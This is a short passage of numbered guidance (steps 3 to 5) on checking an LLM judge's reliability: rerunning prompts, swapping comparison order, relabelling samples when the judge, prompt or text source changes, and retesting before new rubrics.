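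3. Run 50 of the prompts again unchanged. If the judge compares two texts, also run them in the opposite order.
4. Label a new sample of about 50 texts whenever the judge model, the prompt or the source of the texts changes. If the judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, do this at intervals during the run.
5. Run the full test with criterion families before giving the judge a rubric that asks for something different.
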